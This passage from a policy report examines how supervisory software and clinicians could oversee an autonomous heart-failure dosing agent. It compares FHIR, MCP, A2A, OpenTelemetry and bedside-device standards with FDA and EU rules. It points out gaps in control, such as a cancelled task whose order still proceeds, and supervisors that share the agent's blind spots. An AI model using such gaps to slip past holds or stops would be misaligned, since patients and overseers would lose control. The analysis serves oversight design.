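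Explanations don't reliably protect clinicians from a model's errors either. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases with predictions from an AI model. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Adding pictures that highlighted what the model had relied on did not clearly reduce that drop.

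This is why E3 asks a question instead of recommending a dose. If it had opened with "suggest 80 mg", the cardiologist might have agreed without noticing the creatinine result. The agent can show its proposal after the clinician has entered a first decision, so that a disagreement prompts a second look. That takes perhaps an extra minute, which is acceptable for a dose change. In an emergency, the recommendation should come first.

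The experiments concern diagnosis, and most of their participants saw far more wrong advice than a good clinical agent would produce. Rarer errors could make the bias worse, because a clinician who has signed 200 correct dose changes has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

### The dispute over routine approval

ARPA-H argues that ending routine approval would give more patients access to care. Patients with heart disease go without effective, inexpensive treatment because there are too few clinicians to adjust it, and the same shortage limits an agent if a clinician must approve every output. At five minutes each, approving 2,000 outputs a day would take 167 clinician-hours, compared with 13 for reviewing the supervisor's alerts. At one minute each, approval would still take 33 hours. According to Fierce Healthcare, ADVOCATE's manager, Haider Warraich, sees developing the technology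 as a "forcing function" that can lead to a regulatory path for it.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, bases its position on responsibility for the patient. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told the same outlet that AI could help physicians reach more patients, but that autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight" raised serious safety concerns. In June 2026, AMA delegates adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* also sets out its position that AI cannot hold a physician's licence.

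The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026) accepts that medical practice must change along with the technology. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the association still holds that humans must stay in the loop and that AI cannot replace them. The question is already a practical one. A resolution proposed within the AMA in 2026 cites a bill in Congress on letting FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs and a Utah pilot project involving the company Doctronic.

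The AMA's October framework for AI agents is more open than the June policy. Bruce (2026) summarizes it as requiring agents to earn clinical authority through evidence. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports its principle that an agent performing clinical functions must have evidence behind it and keep performing well. The framework also covers which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable. An agent that has earned authority over diuretic doses could presumably change them without a signature each time, although the June policy suggests otherwise. The requirement to keep performing well also fits ARPA-H's plan, because checking it requires continuous monitoring.

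The two sides are therefore closer than "doctors against machines" suggests. They differ partly over responsibility rather than facts. Even if an agent made fewer errors than a cardiologist, somebody would have to answer for the ones it made. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) covers a further framework, published by the AMA on 29 October, on how manufacturers, health systems and physicians should share that responsibility. A physician named on an escalation that never arrived would want to know who must answer for it. Some researchers would settle the matter through legislation. In an interview published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, one of them calls for a statute with "a real federal standard".

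The factual question is whether clinicians who approve every output stop more serious errors than a supervisory agent and the clinicians it calls on. Let *a* be the share of serious errors that clinicians catch when they approve everything, *s* the share that the supervisor flags, and *e* the share of flagged errors that clinicians then handle correctly. Selective escalation is at least as safe, for the errors it is meant to catch, if

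*s* × *e* ≥ *a*.

With *s* at 95 per cent and *e* at 90 per cent, the left side is about 86 per cent. Routine approval would be safer only if clinicians caught more than 86 per cent of errors while reading 2,000 outputs a day, 97 per cent of them acceptable. Experiments on automation bias make that doubtful. But if the two agents share a blind spot that accounts for a third of the errors, *s* falls to about 63 per cent and the left side to 57 per cent, and attentive clinicians might well catch more than that. Nobody has measured any of the three numbers for an agent that changes heart failure drugs.

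ADVOCATE's planned trials will not show whether routine approval by a clinician makes patients safer, because they compare the agent with usual care. Even if patients do better with the agent, routine approval might have made them safer still. If they do worse, the cause might be the agent's treatment rather than the lack of approval. Adding a third group, treated by the same agent but with a clinician approving every dose change, would test the effect of approval directly. It would also show how many patients wait for treatment because approval is late, which is the harm ARPA-H is worried about.

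## Existing standards that cover parts of the interface

Separate standards already cover much of this interface. Hospitals exchange health records in standard formats, software companies have common protocols for AI agents, and makers of ventilators and infusion pumps have worked for more than a decade on rules for controlling each other's devices. Most of these standards define how to send a message, but fewer define what the receiver must do with it, which a clinical agent also needs.

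### The layers of a working standard

ISO's *Accelerating safe, effective and secure remote connected care and mobile health* (2025) defines interoperability as the ability of systems to exchange information and use it. Using the information requires several layers of agreement, which the table illustrates with a hold on the furosemide order.

| Layer | What it settles | For a hold on the 80 mg order |
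|---|---|---|
| Transport | How a message travels and how the receiver knows who sent it | An encrypted connection between the two agents |
| Message format | Which fields a message has | Sender, order, time, reason |
| Shared vocabulary | What the codes and units mean | A code for furosemide; milligrams per day |
| Required behaviour | What the receiver must do, by when, and what it does if it can't | Keep the order back, reply within a second, refuse the order when the hold expires |
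| Profile | Which options of a general standard both products use | Every hold names a proposal and has an expiry time |
| Conformance test | Whether a product does all this | A tester sends a hold and checks that no order arrives |

Two products can agree on the first three layers and still harm a patient. FHIR, the health data format published by the standards organisation HL7, has a type of record called a Task, which requests an action. Suppose a supervisory agent from one company sends a Task with the code "suspend" that points to the patient's furosemide, in order to delay the increase to 80 mg. The message is valid, the code is in the dictionary, and the clinical agent, which comes from another company, reads it without an error. But that company's engineers took "suspend" to apply to the prescription already in force, so the clinical agent suspends the 40 mg tablets, and a patient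 with 2 kg of extra fluid stops taking a diuretic altogether.

ARPA-H measures something close to these lower layers. Its target for handling records is for more than 95 per cent of the clinical agent's transactions in FHIR and HL7v2, an older HL7 format, to succeed in the first year, and more than 97 per cent in the second. The suspended prescription would probably count as a successful transaction under this target.

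### Health record standards

FHIR divides health data into standard record types called resources. Three of them could carry parts of the event stream and some commands:

- **AuditEvent** records who did what to which data, and when. The agent's reading of the old potassium result would fit here.
- **Provenance** records where data came from. It could show that version 3.2 of the agent placed order 5521 on behalf of a named clinician.
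- **Task** records a request, with an owner, a time limit and a status.

The FHIR Task resource comes closest to a command. HL7's suggested codes for it include "suspend", "resume" and "abort", which roughly match hold, release and refuse. But these codes are only examples, and a server that accepts a Task may store it without acting on it. Task also suits escalation, because its separate "received" and "accepted" statuses let a hospital distinguish a delivered page from a case that somebody has taken on. However, FHIR has no general rule for passing on an unanswered Task, for example to the cardiologist after five minutes.

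HL7 is still developing Release 6, and Release 5 remains the current version. HL7's *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)* puts all of Release 6 to a vote as a normative standard, and HL7 expects at least one more ballot. Normative status would bar breaking changes in later versions. Most US record systems use Release 4, from 2018, in which all three resources had only trial-use status. A profile for clinical agents would therefore probably start with Release 4 and need a plan for moving to Release 6.

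SMART App Launch, another HL7 specification, limits what software may do with records. The hospital might issue the clinical agent an access token that lets it read laboratory results and create medication orders, and issue the supervisory agent one that allows only reading. These permissions apply to types of record and can't specify a dose limit such as "furosemide up to 80 mg a day", so another system has to hold that limit.

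A hospital can also use tokens as a crude way to stop an agent, by declining to issue a new one when the current one expires. SMART recommends a token lifetime of five minutes for software that runs without a user. At 200 patient contacts an hour, about 17 more contacts would begin before the last token expired. The agent could still talk to patients afterwards, as with any withdrawal of credentials.

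HL7 also publishes CDS Hooks, a specification that lets outside software check an order. The record system calls a decision support service at set moments, such as when a clinician is about to sign a prescription, and the service returns "cards" marked as information, warning or critical. A supervisory agent could use a card to object to the 80 mg dose. However, a card is advice to a clinician at a screen, and an order that an agent places directly may never trigger the call.

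### HL7's guide to AI transparency

HL7's newest work in this area covers data that AI has produced or changed. *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025) describes the aim as a common format that shows people and downstream systems what came from AI, when, and by which algorithm. HL7 balloted the first version for trial use in January 2026 and planned a developer testing session for the same month. By November, HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* had reached a build labelled 1.0.0, although the page described it as not an authorised publication.

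The guide's one firm requirement is a label on every FHIR resource that AI produced or altered. HL7 made this label mandatory after the ballot and added a field for the certainty of an AI inference. More details, such as the model and the prompt, belong in a Provenance record. That record is optional, so HL7 forbids receiving systems from treating a missing Provenance record as a sign that no AI was involved.

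The label on order 5521 would let the pharmacist's software detect that AI had a part in the prescription. If the manufacturer also supplied Provenance, the pharmacist could find the agent's version and its model card, a short description of a model's purpose and limits. A safety team could use the labels to find every AI-influenced diuretic order in a month.

The labels help with visibility, but only for finished data. HL7 places the AI outside the scope of the guide's requirements, so they do not cover what a running agent must report or which commands it must obey. For example, if the agent tells a patient by telephone to take two tablets and nobody enters that advice into a FHIR record, there is no data to label.

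### General agent protocols

ARPA-H asks builders of the clinical agent to support FHIR, HL7v2 and custom programming interfaces, and builders of the supervisory agent to use programming interfaces and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It encourages both to propose industry standards, so the teams still have to agree on which ones to use to connect their agents.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an AI application to outside tools and data. A hospital could use it to give an agent a tool called "order medicine", with the drug and dose as inputs. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent give another a task and follow its progress. OpenTelemetry is a standard for reporting what software is doing, and its conventions for generative AI provide common names for events such as model calls and tool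 calls.

These specifications change quickly. MCP had four versions between November 2024 and November 2025, so any clinical profile would have to name the exact version it uses. The table compares versions from the second half of 2025.

| | MCP, November 2025 | A2A 0.3 | OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Progress notices and log messages, with free content | Task status, messages and results, as they arise | Named fields for the agent, model and tool calls; conversation text is optional |
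| Cancelling a task | The receiver should try to stop | The receiver tries to stop, with no guarantee | Nothing |
| Asking for human input | A tool provider can put a question to the application's user | A task can have the status "input required" | Nothing |
| Left to the implementer | The tools and their clinical meaning, deadlines, who the human is | The content of tasks, deadlines, who answers | Storage, completeness and every command |

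Cancellation is the most serious weakness for a clinical agent. Under MCP's experimental rules for long-running tasks, a receiver that accepts a cancellation must mark the task as cancelled and should try to stop the work. The task keeps that status even if the work finishes anyway. This does little harm for a web search, but a supervisory agent could read "cancelled" while an order for 80 mg of furosemide was on its way to the pharmacy.

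Both MCP and A2A also describe a connection between two parties, one that makes a request and one that fulfils it. The supervisory agent is neither, because it did not ask for the dose change and does not supply the ordering tool. It could join an MCP connection in two ways. A hospital could route every tool call through it, which would create a gate, but the supervisory agent would see only the tool calls, not the conversation with the patient. Alternatively, the clinical agent could offer the supervisory agent tools of its own, such as "hold an order". MCP would carry the request, but each manufacturer would decide what the tool was called and what it did.

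A2A also conflicts with ADVOCATE. A2A is designed to let agents cooperate without revealing their internal reasoning, plans or tools, which suits companies that want to protect their products. ARPA-H, however, wants the supervisory agent to track the clinical agent's reasoning continuously. A manufacturer could add the reasoning to A2A messages, but the protocol does not require it.

The ways MCP and A2A request human input are also of limited use for reaching a clinician. MCP asks the person using the application, who in home heart care would often be the patient. A2A's "input required" status tells the other agent that the task is waiting for input. Neither protocol routes the request to the cardiologist on call, sets a deadline for a reply or tries someone else if no one answers.

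OpenTelemetry has the best fields for an event stream. It records the model an agent requested separately from the model that answered, which can expose a supplier's overnight update. It also has a standard event for the score and explanation from an evaluation. But its usual record of an operation leaves the product only after the operation ends, and by default it can wait another five seconds to be sent in a batch. If the queue is full, the software discards new records. These choices suit engineers who want to find slow programs without slowing them further, but they would make OpenTelemetry a poor gate for an agent's actions, and an investigator could not assume that the record was complete.

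### The closest precedent: remote control of bedside devices

ISO/IEEE 11073 SDC, short for service-oriented device connectivity, is a family of standards for connecting medical devices from different makers in operating theatres and intensive care. It deserves more attention than the agent protocols because its authors have had to decide how one company's product may safely control another's. Yilmaz, Stegemann and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating machine-readable user interface requirements into open networked operating rooms*, describe its parts, which match the layers above closely:

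| Layer | SDC standard | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 11073-20702 | Finding other devices and exchanging messages safely |
| Message format | 11073-10207 | How a device describes its functions and current state |
| Shared vocabulary | 11073-10101 | Codes for measurements, settings and units |
| Binding | 11073-20701 | How these parts fit together, with clocks and network quality |
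| Required behaviour | 11073-10700 to 10703 | Safety duties in general, and for measurements, alerts and external control |
| Device profiles | 11073-1072x | What a given type of device must offer |

IEEE also has a separate vocabulary for control commands, which covers a device's modes, settings and contextual information.

#### How one device controls another

*Integration of a surgical robotic arm to the connected operating room* (Wickel, Vossel and colleagues, 2023) explains the mechanism. Each device publishes a description of itself as a tree, from the whole device down to single values such as an infusion rate. Other devices can read these values but can change them only through operations the manufacturer has listed in the description. For example, an infusion pump might list "set the rate" but not "change the drug".

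The device that receives a request reports its status. Under the core standard, an operation can be waiting, started, finished, finished "with modification", cancelled or failed. If a controller requests 60 mL an hour and the pump's limit is 50, the pump can set 50 and report the change. A clinical agent could use the same reply if a hospital requested a dose limit between two tested values.

Some actions are dangerous if a single message can start them. Wickel and colleagues describe a method in which the controlling device repeats an identifiable signal for as long as the action should continue, for example while a surgeon presses a foot switch. If the signals arrive late or stop, the controlled device returns to a safe state. However, SDC cannot ensure that the network delay is short enough for a particular use.

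#### Who is responsible for safety

Two devices can be unsafe together even when the commands sent between them are correct. ISO/IEEE (2024) state that implementing the SDC protocol is "not sufficient to demonstrate safety", and add duties for each participant. The maker of the controlled device documents its functions and the conditions for using them safely. The maker of the controlling device analyses the risks of its own intended use. The hospital checks that those conditions are met and tests the connection before using it on patients.

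The difficulty is that the first maker doesn't know who will control its device, or for what purpose. Yilmaz and colleagues surveyed eight manufacturers at a developers' workshop. Seven did not want to share their risk management files with unknown participants, and five wanted to limit how others used their devices. The sample is tiny, but manufacturers of clinical agents have the same reasons for secrecy. If a supervisory agent is allowed to lower another company's dose limit, the agent's developer would need that company's test results for the lower limit.

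One manufacturer in the survey reported that, on its device, whether a new setting needs confirmation depends on several other settings and on calculations that combine them. SDC had no way to express this, and a list of permitted values cannot capture it. Similarly, whether 80 mg of furosemide is acceptable depends on the patient's potassium, kidney function and present dose. An agent that published "0 to 80 mg" as its permitted range would omit these conditions.

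#### How long it took and who uses it

SDC grew out of OR.NET, a German research project that ran from 2012 to 2016 with more than 50 partners, according to Elektroniknet's *Interoperability in the OR*. The core standards followed in 2018. Standards for general safety duties and measurement duties appeared in 2022. The alert standard was due in 2026 and the external control standard in 2027, 15 years after the project began.

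In 2020, HL7 and IHE, an organisation that writes profiles of health standards and runs events to test them, started a joint programme so that manufacturers could implement SDC consistently. The programme produced *Service-oriented Device Point-of-care Interoperability (SDPi)* (2026), a set of four profiles for secure connection, reporting, alerting and external control. The May 2026 version is for trial use and contains no working control functions, which HL7 and IHE have deferred until version 3.0 or later. They expect the first controls to be mild, such as adjusting an alarm limit or starting a blood pressure reading. They have also deferred the messages by which a clinician acknowledges an alert or one device hands an alarm to another, which an escalation would need.

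Control between different makers' devices has worked in demonstrations for years. Dräger's *ICU patient care in an isolation room* (2022) describes, under the heading of external control, a screen that the device maker presented at a trade show in 2022. The screen was outside an isolation room and displayed data from an Arcomed infusion pump and two Dräger devices. The messages between devices were ready long before the makers had a finished standard for sharing the safety work.

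Routine use remains limited. Yilmaz and colleagues reported in 2025 that only a few SDC devices were on the market, all from a single manufacturer or from companies with a private arrangement. Such companies can exchange risk files directly, which avoids the problem an open standard is supposed to solve. More devices may follow. Philips has announced SDC partnerships with Dräger, Hamilton Medical, Getinge and B. Braun, and B. Braun has made a similar commitment with Dräger, but these are statements of intent by companies that sell the equipment. In *Defining a practical path to device interoperability* (2026), Philips itself expects widespread adoption to take time, because hospitals keep equipment for many years and own some devices with SDC and some without.

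IHE's *Service-oriented Device Point-of-Care Interoperability (SDPi)*, an earlier white paper, described how to go from a profile to testing events and then to product certification. Software agents could go through these steps faster than medical devices, because a hospital can update an agent overnight but takes years to replace its ventilators.

#### What would not carry over

SDPi's control profile assumes that both devices are on the same secure hospital network, but a clinical agent usually runs in a manufacturer's data centre and reaches patients at home. SDPi's data model is also a poor fit, because it was designed for current measurements and settings. Wickel and colleagues could not properly send a surgical plan through it and proposed sending the plan as a file instead. A conversation with a patient, or a plan to raise a dose and check potassium a week later, would probably have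 the same problem.

Bedside devices also leave less work unfinished when they stop. A stopped pump has a rate and a remaining volume. SDC has no equivalent of the list of unfinished actions that a stopped agent has to hand over.

### An individual draft on clinical AI accountability

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's basic standards, hosts a draft on human review of clinical AI, *OMP Domain Profile* (Adebayo, Apalowo and Makanjuola, 2026). It proposes six checks, including ones for low confidence, for patients unlike those in the training data and for immediate danger. If there is immediate danger, the system blocks the output, alerts a designated person and stops work on the case until that person has recorded a decision.

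The draft is less official than its title suggests. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and submission implies no endorsement by the IETF. All three authors work for one company, Veridom, and the draft depends on a core protocol that is itself a draft by the same people. The first draft's intended status is informational, so it would not become an internet standard even if the IETF published it. It was due to expire on 7 October 2026 and carried the usual warning to cite it only as "work in progress".

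It also conflicts with ADVOCATE on the central question, because Adebayo and colleagues forbid autonomous action in any decision that directly affects a patient's treatment. A licensed clinician would have to review the furosemide order every time. The reviewer must give independent reasons for changing or overriding the AI's recommendation, but not for approving it. This makes approval easier, although the evidence on automation bias suggests it is the riskier choice. The record format is still worth borrowing, because it stores the reviewer's National Provider Identifier (an identification number for US clinicians), type of licence, decision and time of review with the AI's original recommendation.

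### How much the standards cover

In the table, "covered" means a standard defines the message and enough of its meaning for a clinical agent. "Partly" means the standard has a usable piece, such as a status or a code, but leaves out behaviour that patients depend on. The first column includes SMART, CDS Hooks and the AI transparency guide.

| Function | FHIR and related HL7 work | MCP | A2A | OpenTelemetry | SDC and SDPi | IETF draft |
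|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Judge | Partly | Missing | Missing | Partly | Missing | Partly |
| Hold | Partly | Partly | Missing | Missing | Missing | Partly |
| Change settings | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Partly | Missing |
| Stop | Partly | Partly | Partly | Missing | Partly | Partly |
| Escalate | Partly | Partly | Partly | Missing | Partly | Partly |
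| Track outcomes | Covered | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

FHIR covers outcomes because it already has records for admissions, test results and deaths, though only for events that reach a connected system. Reporting is better covered than its row suggests, because OpenTelemetry's fields for software activity and FHIR's fields for clinical data complement each other. Changing settings has the least support, since only SDC addresses it and SDC's safety rules for control are unfinished.

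### Would a profile be enough?

One view is that clinical agents need only a profile that combines these standards, not a new protocol. The case for this is fairly strong. A profile can make optional features compulsory, specify which codes to use and set deadlines. FHIR and A2A both allow extensions for missing fields. Record vendors already support FHIR and many AI developers know MCP, so anyone proposing a new protocol would have to persuade both groups to build another interface. HL7 took this approach in its AI transparency guide, which sets rules for using existing resources.

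A hold on the furosemide order shows how far this gets:

| What the hold needs | Existing element | What a profile would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| The right target | The item a FHIR Task points to | It must be the proposed increase, never the 40 mg prescription |
| A time limit | The Task's time limit | Whether the order is refused or released at the end |
| Authority | A SMART access token | Permission to hold orders but not to write them |
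| A result | The Task's status | An answer for "too late", and proof that the hold is in force |
| Related actions | Links between Tasks | The message to the patient must wait too |
| A lost connection | Nothing | Whether the order waits or goes out |

Existing standards supply nearly all of the middle column. The right-hand column is the part that prevents harm, and somebody would have to write it from scratch. The resulting document might be called a profile, but much of it would be new.

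The more serious objection is that the underlying standards permit behaviour a clinical profile would have to forbid. For example, MCP allows a task to continue after it has been marked as cancelled. A profile could ban this, but ordinary MCP software would then not comply with it, and manufacturers would lose much of the saving that made reuse attractive. Manufacturers would also depend on specifications that software companies revise several times a year for other purposes. A manufacturer could stay with one version, but if a later version fixed a security fault, the manufacturer would have to keep the fault or retest a medical device.

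A purpose-built protocol would avoid some of these compromises, but it would not remove the need to agree on safety duties. SDC's developers designed a data model and message system specifically for medical devices, and still needed years more to reach that agreement. A team starting afresh with clinical agents would have to design the messages and also negotiate who tests what and who is responsible for a bad command.

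The claim therefore holds for reporting, escalation and outcomes, where a profile mostly has to choose fields and set deadlines. It fails for holds, changes of settings and stops, which need new rules of behaviour even though FHIR or MCP messages can carry the commands. A gate in the hospital's record system would make the weaker standards more acceptable, because a failed cancellation could no longer let the 80 mg order through. Control over what the agent tells the patient by telephone would still depend on the agent obeying the command.

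ADVOCATE's teams may need less time than SDC's did. A diuretic order can usually wait a few minutes, unlike a command to a ventilator, and three clinical agents for heart disease have more in common than the equipment in an operating theatre. But the teams should write the rules of behaviour at the same time as the messages, because SDC's standard for external control is due about nine years after its core messages came out, and ADVOCATE's patient trials begin in less than two years.

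## Who could define the standard

Someone has to write the missing rules of behaviour and someone has to give manufacturers a reason to follow them, and these may be different organisations. ARPA-H can pay engineers to write a protocol but can't require anyone outside ADVOCATE to use it. The FDA rarely designs message formats itself, but it can refuse to authorise a product.

### The argument for one standard

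The argument has three premises:

1. Health systems will run clinical agents from several manufacturers.
2. Separate interfaces make those agents costly to oversee.
3. People already know enough about what a supervisor needs to fix it in a standard.

Hospitals will probably end up with several manufacturers' agents. The FDA authorises a device for a stated use, so a company with a heart failure agent needs new evidence before it can sell one for diabetes, and a specialist company may do so first. Alternatively, a hospital might buy all its agents and their supervisor from the company that supplies its record system. It would then need no open protocol, but the supervisor would be much less independent, since it would probably share a model, and that model's blind spots, with the agents.

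The cost argument rests on the number of connections. Linking *a* clinical agents with *s* supervisory systems takes *a* × *s* custom links, or *a* + *s* adapters if they all use one standard. For 12 agents and three supervisory systems, that means 36 links or 15 adapters. If every product changes four times a year and engineers retest each connection it uses after each change, the custom links need 288 tests a year and the adapters need 60.

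In practice, the saving could be much smaller. With only one supervisory system, a standard doesn't reduce the count, because it replaces *a* links with *a* + 1 adapters. Hospitals will also still test each pair of products in their own record systems. Suppose an adapter costs as much as a custom link, and local setup and testing for each pair costs half as much. The total cost with the standard is then equivalent to 33 custom links, against 36 without it. If local setup and testing costs more than about 58 per cent of a custom link, the standard increases the total cost. To save money, the standard has to specify behaviour precisely enough to keep local testing short.

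Pooled evidence may be a better reason for a standard than cost. In the earlier example, reviewers needed about 1,500 decisions made after an update to detect a rise in serious errors from 3 to 5 per cent. A site whose agent raises 13 diuretic doses a day takes 115 days to reach that number, while ten such sites together take 12 days. If each site waits for its own evidence, the ten will have about 300 extra serious errors before they detect the problem, compared with 30 if they pool their records. A manufacturer can already pool records for its own agent, but a regulator comparing several manufacturers' agents can do so only if their records use the same definitions.

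The weakest premise is that people know enough to set the requirements. Supervisory agents have no track record of overseeing agents that change heart medicines, and researchers still disagree about how useful an agent's stated reasoning is. If a standard required every agent to stream its chain of thought and later models stopped producing a readable one, manufacturers would have to generate text just to pass the conformance test.

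Poor designs can also last for decades in hospitals. HL7v2 dates from the late 1980s, and ARPA-H still asks ADVOCATE's clinical agents to support it so that they can work with older systems. ARPA-H can correct some early mistakes by updating the programme's interoperability standards between phases, but only until the programme ends.

Waiting also makes a standard harder to adopt, because private interfaces become legacy systems. Converting ADVOCATE's four products in 2028 would take four adapters, while converting 15 products a few years later would take 15, and hospitals would have to retrain staff who had learned the old commands. The risk of locking in a poor design is therefore a good reason to hold off on standardizing what an agent must disclose about its reasoning, but not to delay agreeing that a hold on an 80 mg order never suspends the patient's 40 mg tablets.

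### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page for its discussion paper, describes the paper as neither guidance nor a change of policy. The agency also takes no position there on whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

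Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes in detail the FDA's 30-page paper and its 26 questions. The FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Telling someone to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on adjusting long-acting insulin ranks high even though the software only provides information. An agent that doubles a furosemide dose by itself would rank high on both measures.

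Several of the FDA's ideas would need data that a common interface could supply:

| FDA's idea | Applied to the furosemide agent | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original tests periodically | Rerun stored cases after the supplier updates its model | Versions of the model, prompts and rules |
| Have independent clinicians review samples | Read 50 recent dose changes | Complete records that outsiders can read |
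| Monitor for drift | Track how often the agent raises doses | Counts by version and patient group |
| Let supervisory software do some of the monitoring | Check each order as it arises | A live event stream |
| Test escalation | Simulate a patient whose breathlessness worsens over several messages | When the agent escalated, and to whom |
| Test agentic conduct | Make the potassium request fail, then see whether the agent notices before it raises the dose | Results of tool calls, and checkpoints before irreversible actions |

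The FDA would count both too much and too little escalation as failures. It also accepts that supervisory software would itself need evaluation, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

The most important question is whether the agency should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after sale. Innolitics argues that it should, because a study before launch tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared, and its author has campaigned for this trade-off since 2024, so it is not neutral. But the point about versions is sound, since a supplier could replace the language model a month after the study ends.

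The case against the trade is that monitoring finds errors only after patients have been exposed to them. In the pooled example, ten sites would have about 30 extra serious errors before they could detect the change. The trade is much safer if hospitals can restrict the agent within minutes. But repeated testing, sample review and drift monitoring only measure performance, so the FDA would also have to ask for commands for acting on the results.

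The FDA is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from the usual requirement for authorisation before sale while they collect real-world data. MedTech Dive gives the example of Limbic, whose AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Manufacturers of ordinary products cannot yet count on such an arrangement. Lenz points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Lenz also thinks the controls after sale may require new legal powers.

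It is unclear which products the FDA counts as generative AI. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device, although UpDoc's cleared insulin product uses a language model to talk to patients. The FDA may count only the product's fixed dosing algorithm as the device. If so, a standard that covered only the authorised device function might leave out the conversation, where a patient is most likely to mention a symptom such as swollen ankles.

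### Disagreement over who should do the monitoring

The FDA asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). It received more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*) from patients, providers and device companies (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026).

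Care providers want manufacturers to carry most of the responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups consider manufacturers best equipped to evaluate their own tools. In December 2025, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA for risk-based standards that vendors would follow to evaluate their devices after deployment.

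Device companies have resisted uniform rules. The trade association AdvaMed, commenting on an earlier FDA request, argued that there was "no one-size-fits all approach" to performance monitoring and preferred existing quality rules and international consensus standards, MedTech Dive reported. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce likewise asks the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. The Chamber wants tests of specific tasks, including whether a device recognises when to escalate.

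These positions are compatible with a common interface. AdvaMed's objection applies to a single performance rule for every device, and much less to a shared way of reporting performance. A standard could define how an agent reports serious errors without setting the same acceptable error rate for insulin and furosemide.

Responsibility for an agent could be harder to reconcile with control over it. If manufacturers alone are responsible for its performance, hospitals have less reason to pay for a supervisor, and manufacturers have more reason to refuse outside commands. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but that this was "not always happening". When a vendor fails to do so, the hospital will need the record and the power to restrict the agent, whoever is legally at fault.

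### Change control plans and recognised standards

The FDA already has two mechanisms that could give a protocol regulatory weight. One is the predetermined change control plan, such as UpDoc's, which lists the changes a manufacturer may make without applying again and how it will test them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) traces the first such plans to 2020, years before Congress authorised them and the FDA published formal guidance. A single well-documented product could therefore set a pattern for later ones.

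Hall Render notes that these plans fit generative AI imperfectly, because a manufacturer must describe changes in advance and may not know what its supplier will change. A protocol could make some changes easier to plan for by providing tests that the manufacturer can write into the plan before it knows what the next model will be. For example, the plan might allow a new language model if the agent passes the same clinical cases as before, still obeys every hold in the conformance test and reports its new version in each event.

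The FDA also asked about voluntary master files, in which the supplier of a foundation model would give the agency confidential information that device manufacturers could refer to. According to Hall Render, a file might cover the supplier's commitments on updates and whether audit logs are available. Both matter to an outside supervisor, but the hospital would not see the file, so the event stream would still have to include the model's version.

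A recognised consensus standard is a published standard, or part of one, that the FDA lets manufacturers use to show that a device meets specific requirements. A manufacturer that declares its device conforms can submit less supporting detail on those requirements. Anyone may ask the FDA to recognise a standard, and US law gives the agency 60 days to answer. The standard must come from a recognised standards organisation, so code that ADVOCATE's teams post online would not qualify by itself.

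Manufacturers could also ignore a recognised protocol and show by other means that their agents are safe. That would be acceptable for many technical standards, but here it would defeat much of the protocol's purpose, because the hospital's supervisor could not connect to those agents.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

In the FDA's announcement, Michelle Tarver, who runs the agency's device centre, called the approach a potential model for regulators around the world. The European Union already has a law, the AI Act, that requires logs and a way to stop high-risk AI systems. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk under the Act if the device rules require an independent body to assess it. Those rules generally require such an assessment for software that makes treatment decisions, so an agent that changes furosemide doses would almost certainly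 be high-risk.

| Article | Requirement | What it leaves open for a clinical agent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Which fields to record, and in what format |
| 14 | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system, and must be able to guard against automation bias | Whether another company's software can send the stop, and who takes over the patient |
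| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Whether a hospital or a supervisor can read them live |
| 26 | The deployer assigns competent overseers with the necessary authority, monitors the system and suspends it if it presents a risk | How a hospital monitors an agent that runs in the manufacturer's data centre |

In the Act's terms, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, so a hospital could comply even if the manufacturer held all the useful records. Under Article 14, stopping the system must bring it to a safe state. For a furosemide agent, that should mean more than switching it off, but the Act does not mention unfinished orders or missing blood tests.

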